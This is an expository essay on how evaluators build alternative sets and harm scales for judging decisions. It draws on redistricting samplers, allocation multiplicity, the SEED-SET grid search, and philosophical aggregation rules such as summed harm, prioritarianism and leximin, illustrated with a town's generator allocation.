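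A sampler that fails on 25 precincts will probably fail on 6,000, but one that passes may still fail on the larger map. This limit is easy to overlook in court. When plaintiffs in New Mexico tried to exclude an expert's simulated maps, *The Legislative Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Opposed Motion to Exclude Expert Report* (2023) defended the expert by citing Fifield and colleagues' validation study, which had not tested the expert's hybrid of Markov chain and sequential Monte Carlo methods.

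### Which distribution is neutral

Even a perfect sampler needs a target distribution, and researchers disagree about which one is neutral. McWhorter and DeFord (2025) point out in *The Marked Edge Walk* that most possible maps have extremely irregular shapes, so giving every map the same chance of being sampled would mainly compare the real map with maps that nobody would draw.

The usual alternative favors compact maps by counting spanning trees. A spanning tree is a set of links that joins all the precincts in a district without forming a loop, and a compact district generally has more of them than a sprawling one. Under the spanning tree distribution, a map's probability is proportional to the product of its districts' spanning tree counts. *Balanced Spanning Tree Distributions Have Separation Fairness* (2025) calls this distribution the most popular target.

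This preference can be enormous. McWhorter and DeFord sampled a map of Texas's congressional districts from a version of this distribution and found that it was about 10⁴⁶⁶ times as likely as the map Texas had adopted. No law requires compactness to count that heavily or mentions spanning trees.

ReCom, a sampler that experts often use in court, has no known target distribution. It merges two neighboring districts, draws a random spanning tree across the merged area and cuts one link to make two new districts. *A Cycle Walk for Sampling Measures on Spanning Forests for Redistricting* (2025) notes that different versions of ReCom produce different distributions.

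The way an evaluator samples options can change an option's percentile. In the four-generator example, if the evaluator samples by sending each generator to a random site, there are 81 equally likely assignments. Twelve of them produce (2,1,1), but only one produces (4,0,0). On summed harm, (2,1,1) had a percentile of 79 when all 15 options counted equally. Its percentile falls to 68 if the evaluator weights the other options by how often this procedure produces them, even though the options and their harms are unchanged.

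Tapp, Proebsting and Ramsay (2025), in *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles*, measured how much such choices matter for real maps. They built 315 ensembles of 20,000 maps each, covering the congressional districts and both legislative chambers of seven states. A stronger preference for keeping counties whole changed the average number of Democratic seats by up to 0.74, in North Carolina's 120-seat lower chamber. It raised that average in some states and lowered it in others. In Wisconsin's 99-seat lower chamber, it changed the number of competitive seats by almost three.

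These shifts are too small to make an extreme gerrymander look typical, but they could change the result in a close case. By contrast, tightening or loosening the population rule around its usual level had almost no effect on any score. A rule can remove many options without changing the results if those options resemble the ones that remain.

Newer samplers give researchers more control over the target distribution. In *The Balanced Up-Down Walk* (2026), McWhorter and DeFord trace the development of these samplers from early methods that moved one area at a time. Their sampler corrects fully for the number of spanning trees. They tested it on a New Hampshire county with 34,225 possible two-district maps, and it found 99% of them in a million steps and all of them in ten million. The maps it found last were less compact. According to *Redistricting from the Bottom Up* (2026), there is evidence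 that this sampler and the cycle walk both sample from targets that depend less on spanning trees.

Being able to sample from any target distribution doesn't tell anyone which to choose, and a typical map isn't necessarily fair. If a group makes up 30% of a state's voters and is spread evenly across the state, it will be a minority in every district, even if a computer draws the districts neutrally. Arguments about race and voting often depend on this point. In a *Yale Law Journal* essay, Duchin and Spencer criticized the simulation study in an article on the Voting Rights Act as "unsupported by the methods".

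The law has since moved toward treating the set of alternatives as the standard. The Supreme Court decided *Louisiana v. Callais* on April 29, 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* describes the ruling as narrowing the Voting Rights Act. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Act now entitles minority voters to whatever chance of success results from the permissible criteria that a state sets as its "algorithmic parameters". Any alternative maps that challengers offer must also meet the state's legitimate aims without using race as a criterion. The state that drew the disputed map therefore has a large say in which alternatives it can be compared with.

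### Letting models supply the options

An evaluator could also build the list from the decisions that good models would make. This automatically leaves out absurd options, but it can leave out many good ones too. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which more people qualify for something than can have it, and defines the utility of an allocation as the share of the selected people who are qualified.

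Suppose ten people want five places and six of them are qualified. An allocation with four qualified people and one unqualified person has a utility of 80%. There are 15 ways to choose the four qualified people and 4 ways to choose the unqualified one, so 60 allocations have this utility. With 100 people, 50 of them qualified, and 25 places, about 2 × 10¹⁹ allocations include exactly 21 qualified people.

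Jain and colleagues used partly synthetic hospital records to simulate a care program for patients with chronic illnesses. In one version, 1,000 patients competed for 250 places, and about 32% qualified because they would have several chronic illnesses the following year. The researchers trained many models in four ways and kept those whose accuracy was close to the best. Each model gave the places to the 250 patients it scored highest.

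Slightly altering the internal weights of a neural network produced about 1,000 good models but only 54 different allocations. Retraining on different samples of the data worked much better because each model produced a different allocation.

Even the varied allocations were alike in important ways. Any two of them treated a given patient the same way at least 95% of the time, compared with 80% for two random allocations of equal utility. Between 10% and 30% of the qualified patients, depending on the method, never got a place from any model. The models also tended to pick older patients.

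Racial disparities showed the same skew. The researchers calculated the ratio of chronic illnesses among the selected Black patients to those among the selected White patients. A ratio above 1 means the selected Black patients were sicker, which suggests they faced a higher bar. The lowest ratio in any model's allocation averaged between 1.12 and 1.19, but an allocation with a ratio of 0.86 would have had the same utility. An evaluator who took the list of alternatives from the models would think the lowest ratio the hospital could achieve was about 1.12.

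A serious objection to using all the equal-utility allocations instead is that the researchers could identify them only because they knew who became ill the following year, which the hospital would not have known. The hospital could have given the places to any 250 patients, so it could have made any of these allocations, but perhaps no rule that used only the existing records would have led to the fairest ones. An evaluator who ranks decisions with hindsight may therefore be blaming a system for bad luck. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and treat the missing allocations as a reason to collect better information.

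They also tried a partial lottery, in which the highest-scoring patients received three quarters of the places and the next patients in line drew lots for the rest. This lowered utility by about 1%. With 250 places, it added little variety, since two allocations still agreed about a given patient 94% of the time. With 500 places, agreement fell to 89%.

### Searching for the options that matter

When each option takes a lot of computation to simulate, an evaluator may prefer to simulate only the most useful ones. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for power grids, among other systems. In its larger test grid, an option specifies which of 20 locations get a local source of power. It also sets a limit at each location on reactive power, which helps to hold the voltage steady. There are 1,048,576 ways to choose the locations, and the limits can take any value, so nobody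 could list every option.

A simulator calculates four results for each plan: how even the voltage is across the grid, what the plan costs, how well it serves rural and neglected areas, and how reliably the voltage stays high enough. SEED-SET then fits two statistical models. One predicts the four results from the plan, and the other predicts how much a stakeholder would like them.

A language model (GPT-4o) stands in for the stakeholder to provide training data for the second model. It reads a written description of what the stakeholder cares about, compares the results of two plans and picks one. SEED-SET chooses the next pair of plans by adding up three estimates: how much the pair will reveal about the results, how much it will reveal about the stakeholder's preferences, and how much the stakeholder will like the plans. The first two estimates favor unfamiliar plans, and the third favors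 promising ones.

On the larger grid, where each plan has 40 adjustable parts, SEED-SET found better plans than random sampling or any of the three other search methods in the main comparison. One competing method predicted preferences directly from the plan, without first predicting the results. It beat random sampling on a small grid but not on the larger one. MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* reports that SEED-SET produced more than twice as many optimal test cases as the baseline methods in the same time.

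"Optimal" here means best according to a formula that the researchers wrote to imitate the stakeholder's instructions, which scores a plan by its service to neglected areas minus half its cost. The experiment therefore shows that the search is good at finding what someone has asked for. For a stakeholder who cared about neglected areas, it found expensive plans that served them well, and for one who cared about cost, it found cheap plans that did not. The researchers have not yet run a user study to see whether the plans help people make real decisions.

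A guided search is useful for estimating regret because it may find an excellent option that a random sample would miss. It is a poor basis for a percentile because it is designed to collect options that the stakeholder would like, so a good decision could look mediocre among them.

### What an exhaustive list leaves out

A list of alternatives is complete only for one description of the options. The town has 15 options if each generator stays where it is. If the town could move them once, halfway through the blackout, there would be 15 × 15 = 225 schedules, and the hospital and the estate could take turns. Neither list includes borrowing a fifth generator from the next town. An AI system that answers in words might suggest this, and the evaluator would find no matching option on either list.

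The set of possible electoral maps depends on the rules for drawing them. Iowa's constitution keeps counties whole, so its mapmakers group 99 whole counties into districts. They would have far more maps to choose from if they could split counties. SEED-SET also relies on a fixed description, since Parashar and colleagues assume that the range of possible plans and the full set of results worth measuring are known in advance. They warn that the testing can be inaccurate if the set of results is incomplete.

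The harms also depend on a simulator. The simulator in the power grid study calculates how the grid behaves once it has settled, so a plan that caused trouble while the power was being switched could still score well. In the town, suppose that two generators at the hospital would really leave three people dead instead of two. This error of one death would raise the summed harm of (2,0,2) from 1.4 to 1.5, and it would tie with four other options instead of being the sole winner.

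Simulator errors matter more when the list of options is longer, because the option with the best score is often one that the simulator overrates. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. If all 3,268,760 ways of choosing ten applicants do the same harm, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best-scoring choice will seem about 0.25 better than it is. A system that picked an ordinary group will then appear to have a regret of about 0.25, although its true regret is zero. With 15 options, the same errors would produce a false regret of about 0.09.

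## Measuring harm and putting it on a common scale

A simulator can predict that two patients will die if the hospital gets two generators, but a harm table also needs a baseline, because harming people means leaving them worse off than they would or should have been. Philosophers disagree about what that baseline should be. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) report in *Quantifying Harm* that one philosopher, Bradley, called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace the concept.

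### Worse off than what?

One possible baseline is the status quo, which for the town is the day before the storm. Compared with that day, (2,0,2) results in two deaths, 1,000 evacuations and a cost of $10 million. Another possible baseline is a default action, such as leaving all four generators in storage. Ten patients would have died under that default, so by comparison (2,0,2) saves eight lives and harms nobody.

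An evaluator could also compare each party's result with the best result it could have had under any available option. In the town this gives the same figures as the status quo baseline, because four generators prevent all the harm at any one site. But if three more patients were going to die whatever the town did, the status quo baseline would count their deaths as harm under every option, while the best-available baseline would not count them at all.

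Adding the same number of deaths to every option doesn't change how the options rank on summed harm, and range scaling removes the addition. The choice of default action can distort the ranking more. If the default is to leave the generators in storage, using them never leaves anyone worse off than the default would. An evaluator that counts gains as zero harm would then score all 15 options at zero, including those under which ten people die.

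Beckers and colleagues object to default actions for a similar reason. They consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under both, 80% of patients survive, but doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

An earlier proposal by Richens, Beard and Thompson explains this preference by comparing each treatment with doing nothing. Treatment 1 then harms nobody, and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because it kills them when they would have recovered on their own. But doing nothing also harms nobody on this account, even though half the patients die. A doctor trying to minimize harm would rather withhold treatment than give Treatment 2.

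### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, d, which is a level of well-being that counts as normal or acceptable. If a person ends up with utility u and would have had u′ under some alternative, then

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u).

When an action has several alternatives, its harm is the largest amount found by comparing it with each of them. Suppose the customary tip on a $100 meal is $20. A customer who has only $5 and leaves all of it does the waiter no harm, because no better tip was possible. Leaving only $1 would do $4 of harm. A customer with $30 does no harm by leaving the customary $20, though $30 would have been better for the waiter.

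The decision must also have caused the outcome. A treatment can kill a patient whom the disease would have killed later, so asking only whether the outcome would have happened anyway can miss the cause. The definition therefore lets the evaluator hold some other facts fixed when testing for a cause.

If the default is being cured, Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills. Under Treatment 1, 20% of patients also die. Treatment 2 would have cured four fifths of them, so Treatment 1 harms 16% of all patients. Treatment 1 still does less harm, and withholding treatment no longer looks harmless. But the 16% depends on which other treatments are available. If Treatment 2 did not exist, Treatment 1 would harm no one, although the same patients would die.

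The choice of default can also change which option does less harm. Suppose a patient can stay on a medicine that keeps them stable at a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that has a 10% chance of killing them (utility 0) and otherwise cures them completely (utility 1). If the default is full health, the operation does less expected harm. If the patient has grown used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and the operation has an expected harm of 0.05.

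Beckers and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage and apply it to a well-known problem for utilitarians. Five patients each need a different organ, and a hospital could save them all by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by. If the default is each person's current condition, killing Billy harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

That default works badly for scarce resources. Under it, a hospital that threw away a donated liver would not count as harming any of the patients waiting for it. Making recovery the default fixes the liver case but brings back the problem with Billy, since leaving him alone would then count as harming five people.

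### Harm to many people

The obvious way to combine harms across people is to add them up, which assumes that one person's unit of harm equals another's. Beckers and colleagues point out that even then, a sum leaves out who is harmed. Suppose a policy does one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Most people would feel differently about it if the victims all belonged to one poor minority than if they were random members of the population.

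The proposed remedy lists the groups that deserve protection and adds a penalty α to the sum if any listed group's average harm exceeds the average for everyone by more than β. For example, a listed group of 2,000 people has an average harm of 0.5 if all the victims belong to it, but about 0.01 if the victims are chosen at random from the whole population. With β at 0.1, the penalty applies only in the first case. A protected group could also be a single person, such as Billy.

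In the town example, suppose the evaluator treats the three parties as the protected groups and sets β at 0.3. The only option without a penalty is then (1,2,1), which ranks above (2,0,2) if α is above 0.1. The rule is crude because a group just over the threshold adds as much as one far over it, and a neighborhood left off the list gets no protection. If every option burdens some listed group, they all get the same penalty and the ranking goes back to the plain sum.

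### Where the numbers come from

Simulators apply the same assumptions to every option, which keeps the comparison consistent but repeats any mistake in the assumptions. Range scaling cancels some mistakes, such as doubling every death toll at the hospital, because the highest toll doubles too. Mistakes about the worst case are much more serious because the worst case sets the scale for all the other options. The winner changed, for example, when the engineer expected 25 deaths at an unpowered hospital instead of ten. Worst cases also tend to be rare, so there is little data for correcting estimates of them.

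Experts can consider factors that no simulator includes, but they disagree when information is missing. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Harmonics* that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings. Averaging several experts' ratings reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share.

Lay raters also disagree. In a study cited by Vei and colleagues, crowdworkers could not agree whether nearly identical tweets were hate speech or merely offensive. Small risks are another difficulty, as a puzzle from the philosopher Norcross shows. Most people think one death is worse than five million moderate headaches. They also seem to think the headaches are worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people will drive to a shop for headache medicine. But they think the same risk is worse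 than one death if it comes from a poisonous gas spreading through a city.

These judgments appear to form a cycle. Beckers and colleagues suggest this happens because people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas. Their formula can reproduce both reactions if the evaluator multiplies each harm by a weight w(p) instead of by its probability p.

An evaluator who relied on lay people's estimates of probability would copy their mistakes into the harm table. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, presumably because they overestimated the chance of another attack, which led to more deaths overall. It seems better to ask lay people how bad an outcome would be and get its probability from another source.

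Language models can rate thousands of outcomes cheaply, as GPT-4o did for the power grid plans in SEED-SET. Averaging a hundred ratings from one model reduces the randomness but not the model's biases. These biases are most dangerous when the same model makes the decision and rates the harms. If it missed a harm when choosing, it will probably miss it again when rating, and its choice will rank too high.

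Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that a system's behavior alone cannot reveal what harm it expected. In one of their examples, two different internal models of a medical AI fit everything observers have seen, but the models favor opposite treatments for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure.

### The case for range scaling

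Even accurate numbers may not be comparable between people, which is known as the problem of interpersonal comparison. Economists often measure utility through choices between lotteries. If someone is indifferent between an option and a 70% chance of their best outcome (with a 30% chance of their worst), that option is 70% of the way up their scale. But as Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, if a function U fits a person's choices, so does aU + b for any positive a. Multiplying someone's utilities by ten therefore fits their choices equally well, but gives that person ten times the weight when utilities are summed.

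Range scaling puts people's utilities on a common scale by giving everyone's worst and best outcomes the same two values. Adding up utilities on this scale is called relative utilitarianism. To justify this rule, Dhillon and Mertens weakened Arrow's conditions, chiefly by dropping the requirement that society ignore how intense people's preferences are. They proved that only relative utilitarianism satisfies the weakened conditions.

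In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) instead start from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under this theorem, if individuals and society all rank lotteries by expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights.

Karni and Weymark fix the weights by adding the axiom that society should be indifferent when two people want opposite things equally strongly and nobody else cares. If the evaluator measures strength of preference on the 0-to-1 scale, this axiom makes all the weights equal.

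Most of the argument depends on that way of measuring strength. The economist Amartya Sen argued against Harsanyi that utilities that explain choices between lotteries need not measure well-being. Karni and Weymark accept that using them this way is a moral assumption, which treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they don't. The assumption is reasonable when two villages share generators, but much harder to defend when one party may lose lives and another may lose money.

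### The case for variance scaling

Variance scaling uses the whole spread of a party's harms instead of only the two ends:

scaled harm = (harm − mean harm) / standard deviation.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) defend it in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but comparing theories has the same mathematical form as comparing people. They also suggest, more speculatively, using it to combine different values, such as human well-being and the environment, which is close to what a harm table requires.

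They aim to give each theory "equal say", and they argue that range scaling fails to do this. Suppose Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that sorts nearly all actions into "permissible" and "absolutely wrong", with lying counted as absolutely wrong. After range scaling, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

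Two formal arguments support variance scaling. First, a theory that scores all options equally has no influence on a decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from being equal. If we use straight-line distance, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. Second, we can consider how much better decisions would become, by a theory's own standards, if Sophie believed the theory slightly more. Under some assumptions about her prior uncertainty, only variance scaling makes this gain the same for every theory.

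But the result depends on how distance is measured. If distance means the largest single difference, equal say leads back to range scaling. The paper's preference for variance is tentative.

Equal influence is also a strange goal for a harm table. Suppose one party suffers a total loss under one of 15 options, and another suffers an equally bad loss under seven. After variance scaling, the gap between loss and no loss is 4.0 for the first party and 2.0 for the second, so the rarer loss counts twice as much even though both parties have the same amount at stake.

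Variance also depends on how the evaluator divides up the options. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give an example with two theories and four options, where both theories' scores have a variance of 54. Splitting one option into two morally identical versions changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so one theory loses influence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord fix this by giving each option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size.

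In the town, housing's rescaled harms vary less than the other parties', so variance scaling gives housing about 1.32 times as much weight as each of the others. The winner is still (2,0,2), but (1,2,1) would win if housing's weight reached 1.33. Adding the 20 options that leave generators idle raises housing's weight to 1.63, so (1,2,1) wins. Giving the idle options a size of zero would make (2,0,2) the winner again, but somebody would have to choose the sizes, just as redistricting researchers have to choose how likely each map should be.

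### Using ranks instead

An evaluator who ranks the options for each party doesn't have to measure how far apart they are. Under the Borda rule, an option's score for each party is the number of options that are worse for that party minus the number that are better. The evaluator then adds up the option's scores across all parties.

| Scaling before adding | Best of 15 options | Best of 35 options |
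|---|---|---|
| Range | (2,0,2) | (2,0,2) |
| Variance | (2,0,2) | (1,2,1) |
| Ranks | (2,1,1), (1,2,1) and (1,1,2) tie | The same three tie |

The three options tie because, with 15 options, the first generator raises a party's score by nine points at every site, whether it saves six lives or keeps 100 people at home. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule only when a theory gives just a ranking, because the rule discards any further information. Suppose one theory scores three options at 10, 9 and 0, and an equally likely theory scores them at 0, 90 and 100. The middle option is nearly the best on both theories, and it wins by 1.8 to 1 after range scaling, but all three options tie when only their ranks are counted.

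Ranks can also change when one option is split into several equivalent ones. In another of their examples, diverting a runaway trolley is the best option, but adding a second, equivalent way to flip the switch makes doing nothing the best option.

### A trivial harm can look like a grave one

Suppose the industrial park's losses were all a million times smaller, so that it stood to lose $50 instead of $50 million. Its rescaled harms would stay the same, because each loss would still be the same fraction of the largest one. So (2,0,2) would still have the lowest summed harm, and the town would accept two deaths that it could have prevented with (4,0,0) to save industry $40.

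Variance scaling and ranks also discard the original size of the harm. Someone reading only the scaled table would see a 1 for industry and a 1 for the hospital, and could not tell that one meant $50 and the other ten deaths. An evaluator who publishes scaled harms should also publish the harms in their original units.

### Why other options affect the scale

Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Any scale calculated from the option set breaks this condition, because a third option can change the highest harm, the average or the ranks, and so change how much the difference between the other two counts for each party. This is why dropping five bad options changed the winner in the town.

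The town's options also formed a cycle when the evaluator rescaled the harms for each pair. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any scale of this kind can produce such cycles.

Some economists think Arrow's condition is too strong. Dhillon and Mertens argue that showing one person's preference between two options is stronger than another person's requires comparing both options with further alternatives. Schlag (2023) also defends letting context affect the ranking. This view is persuasive when the other options reveal something about how much people care, but less so when an evaluator has added options just to lengthen the list.

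According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, if a method builds a common scale from the utilities alone, respects unanimous preferences, and doesn't let one party decide everything, it can be neither independent of irrelevant alternatives nor immune to lying.

If the parties report their own harms, they may lie. Suppose the industrial park overstates its losses, claiming $30 million instead of $20 million with one generator, and $25 million instead of $10 million with two. The option with the lowest summed harm is then (1,0,3), which gives industry a third generator and causes four deaths at the hospital instead of two.

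Setting the scale across all the decisions a system might face reduces the dependence on other options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer these "broad" scales, partly because they allow a decision to matter more to one theory than to another. MacAskill and colleagues lean towards "narrow" scales, which are set separately for each decision, because people can hardly tell where an option falls among all conceivable options. A broad scale is easier to set in an AI evaluation, because the evaluator knows every case in the test and can use the highest and lowest harms across all of them. Adding new cases could still change the scale.

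### What a fixed scale costs

A scale in dollars or years of life doesn't depend on the set of options, but somebody has to state how much each harm counts on it. If the town assigns a value of $10,000 to keeping a resident at home, the best option depends on the value it assigns to a life.

| Value of a life | Option with the lowest total cost |
|---|---|
| $2.5 million to $10 million | (2,0,2) |
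| $10 million to $30 million | (3,0,1) |
| Over $30 million | (4,0,0) |

Range scaling had already implied a price of $5 million per life, although nobody chose that figure. Many people dislike putting a price on a life, but stating the price at least lets them object to it. Measuring harm in life-years avoids pricing a life directly, but it counts saving a 30-year-old for more than saving an 80-year-old, and life-years still have to be converted to the same scale as evacuations and lost income.

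An exchange rate between two moral theories that is agreed for one case may not hold for others. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism, which adds up well-being, with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people who have had less. In their example, a drug gives a patient nine more years of life, which utilitarianism counts as 9 units. Prioritarianism takes the square root of a person's total years, so the drug is worth √25 − √16 = 1 unit for a 16-year-old but only about 0.54 for a 64-year-old. Matching the two scales on the older patient instead of the younger one nearly doubles the exchange rate.

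### AI Harmonics, an ordinal alternative

Vei and colleagues avoid exchange rates by asking only for an order. Their method ranks categories of harm from AI, such as physical or financial harm, using 816 expert annotations of real incidents. The evaluator first ranks nine groups of people by how serious it is to harm them. The example order starts with artists and content creators and ends with vulnerable groups, government and the general public.

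For each category of harm, the method then works out what share of the harm fell on each group. It plots the groups' ranks against these shares, added up from the lowest-ranked group to the highest, and the score, AIH, is the area under the curve. This works out as

AIH = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) / number of groups.

Harm spread evenly over the nine groups scores 0.5. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51.

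The evaluator supplies only an order, but averaging the ranks treats the gaps between consecutive ranks as equal. The order also applies to groups of people rather than to harms, so a category in which workers lose a hand would score the same as one in which they lose a day's pay.

Vei and colleagues tested how much the order of the nine groups matters by swapping randomly chosen pairs of adjacent groups once, twice or five times. The rankings of the harm categories hardly changed, with correlations between 0.97 and 1.00. But this is a mild test, since completely reversing the order takes 36 such swaps.

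They also calculated the lowest and highest scores any order could produce. For political and economic harms, these were 0.13 and 0.86, so the example order had given that category nearly its highest possible score. Reversing the order turns every score x into 1 − x, which would move political and economic harms from first place to last.

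## Summed, worst-group and lexical metrics

Summed harm, worst-group harm and lexical ordering each gave a different winner in the town with four generators. Anyone who uses one of them should be able to explain why they chose it. Each has its own moral argument, axioms and well-known weakness. In the formulas below, hᵢ is the normalized harm to party i and n is the number of parties.

### Summed harm

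summed harm = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

The best-known defense of adding is Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which derives a weighted sum from expected utility and respect for unanimous preferences. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi also gave two other arguments for adding. In one, which Mongin and Pivato trace to a few lines in a 1953 paper, an impartial observer must choose an option without knowing which of the affected people they will turn out to be. An observer who has an equal chance of being each person and wants the lowest expected harm will choose the option with the lowest average harm, which also has the lowest sum. In the town, an observer with a one-third chance of being each party expects a harm of 1.4/3, or about 0.47, under (2,0,2), and no other option gives less.

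The other argument relies on separability, the condition that people who fare equally well under two options should not affect how those options rank. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected to theories that break this condition because they can make how well people lived in ancient Egypt relevant to whether someone should have a child today.

Adding harms also removes the need to agree on what counts as zero harm for each party, since changing a party's zero shifts every option's total by the same amount. Endriss (2010) reports in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that, under mild technical conditions, the sum is the only rule with this property that also treats everyone alike, respects unanimity, is separable and never penalizes a transfer that reduces inequality.

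But the sum depends on how the evaluator lists the parties. Suppose the housing estate has a north block and a south block with 500 residents each, and the generators keep northern residents at home first. If the evaluator lists the blocks as two parties, housing counts twice, and the option with the lowest sum is then (0,4,0), which keeps everyone on the estate at home and lets ten people die in the hospital.

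Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, allows weights for group size. If each block gets half the weight that the whole estate had, (2,0,2) wins again. Choosing equal weights is also a value judgment. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that even a model's accuracy is an unweighted average, so using it to compare models assumes that a correct prediction matters equally for everyone.

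The main objection to the sum is that it ignores who bears the harm. In an example from Endriss, giving one person a well-being of 101 and another 0 produces a higher sum than giving them 50 each. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a more realistic choice, between a suburb that would suit a healthy child and a city where a sick child could get treatment. Parfit gave the healthy child a well-being of 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the sick child 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher sum, 34 to 30.

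Prioritarians reply that the sum can be repaired by giving extra weight to people who are worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the formula

prioritarian value = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where wᵢ is person i's lifetime well-being and g is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root. An extra unit of well-being then adds more value when it goes to someone with less.

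The choice of g determines how much priority the worse off get. With square roots, the suburb still wins in Nagel's case, by 8 to 7.63. With a steeper function, −1/w, the city wins, by −0.150 to −0.151. Choosing between them therefore requires deciding how much priority to give the worse off, as well as whether to give it.

Applying prioritarian weights to a harm table can go wrong, because giving priority to the worse off requires knowing how well off people were before the decision, and the table lists only what they lose. Suppose a decision would cut either a rich person's well-being from 200 to 150 or a poor person's from 30 to 10. An evaluator who squares the harms will protect the rich person, whose loss is larger. If the evaluator instead takes the square root of each well-being level before subtracting, the poor person's loss is 2.3 and the rich person's is 1.9, so the poor person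 is protected.

Harsanyi's followers object that prioritarians sometimes choose what is worse for everyone in expectation. In the encyclopedia's example, a coin toss gives one of two people a well-being of 80 and the other 20, so each expects 50. Under the square-root version, the toss is only as good as giving each person 45. A prioritarian who used that version would therefore choose to give both people 46 for certain over the coin toss, although each expects more from the toss.

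This objection assumes that the best option for a person under uncertainty is the one that maximizes their expected well-being. If avoiding a drop to 20 matters more to each of them than a chance of 80, a certain 46 may be better for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the conflict disappears if the function that describes people's caution about their own well-being is the same as g.

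### Worst-group harm and leximin

worst-group harm = the largest of h₁, h₂, …, hₙ

The worst-group metric is usually linked to John Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Like Harsanyi, Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be. But he rejected Harsanyi's view that they should assign equal probabilities to the possibilities, and argued that they would protect themselves against the worst position. Rawls meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, so it supports using worst-group harm for a single decision about generators only by analogy.

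Worst-group harm has an advantage when the numbers are rough, because it uses only the order of the harms. Stretching the common scale therefore doesn't change the ranking. If an evaluator squares every rescaled harm in the town, (1,2,1) still has the lowest worst-group harm, but it also replaces (2,0,2) as the one with the lowest sum. The evaluator still has to compare harms across parties, for example by judging whether 700 evacuations are worse than four deaths.

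The worst-group metric ignores everyone except the worst-off party. Suppose the storm also cut off a village that the town's generators cannot reach, so that the village's harm is 1 on a fixed scale whatever the town does. If the evaluator adds the village to the harm table, all 15 options tie. The metric can then no longer rank the options, even though none of them affects the village, and separability rules out this kind of result.

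Leximin solves this problem because it moves on to the next-worst harm whenever two options tie. The village's harm is the same under every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

The axiom most closely associated with leximin is Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose one person is worse off than another under both of two options, and nobody else is affected. The axiom then ranks the option that is better for the worse-off person higher, however little that person gains and however much the other loses. Leximin is the only complete ranking that satisfies this axiom, treats everyone alike and always places one option above another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

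Leximin is also harder to turn into a score. Endriss notes that no numerical function represents it across all possible levels of well-being, although a weighted sum can approximate it. The sum sorts the harms from most to least severe and gives them weights of 1, α, α² and so on. The approximation improves as α approaches zero.

Absolute priority for the worst off leads to extreme conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of people with a serious chronic illness, one of whom, Darsh, also gets headaches. One pill can either cure everyone else or stop Darsh's headaches from becoming slightly worse. Because Darsh is the worst off, leximin requires giving Darsh the pill, even if the group has thousands of members.

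This conclusion is hard to avoid without accepting another unwelcome one. *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, by Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, proves that two modest requirements cannot both be met by a ranking that avoids cycles, prefers options that are better for everybody, and stays the same when every person is replaced by the same number of identical copies. The first requirement is that a gain for a worst-off person should outweigh sufficiently small losses to the best-off people, however many there are. The second is that large enough gains for everyone else should outweigh a small enough loss to one person.

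Leximin violates the requirement about large gains for everyone else. Under the plain sum and the usual prioritarian formulas, enough trivial benefits to the best off can outweigh a serious loss to the worst off.

One way out is to drop the condition about copies. For example, an evaluator could double the weight at each step from the best-off person to the worst-off. With two people, well-being levels of 3 and 10 then score 16 and beat levels of 5 and 5, which score 15. But with two copies of each person, the equal outcome wins by 75 to 66. A city made up of two identical towns would therefore reach a different decision from either town alone. Fleurbaey and colleagues consider this reason enough to keep the condition.

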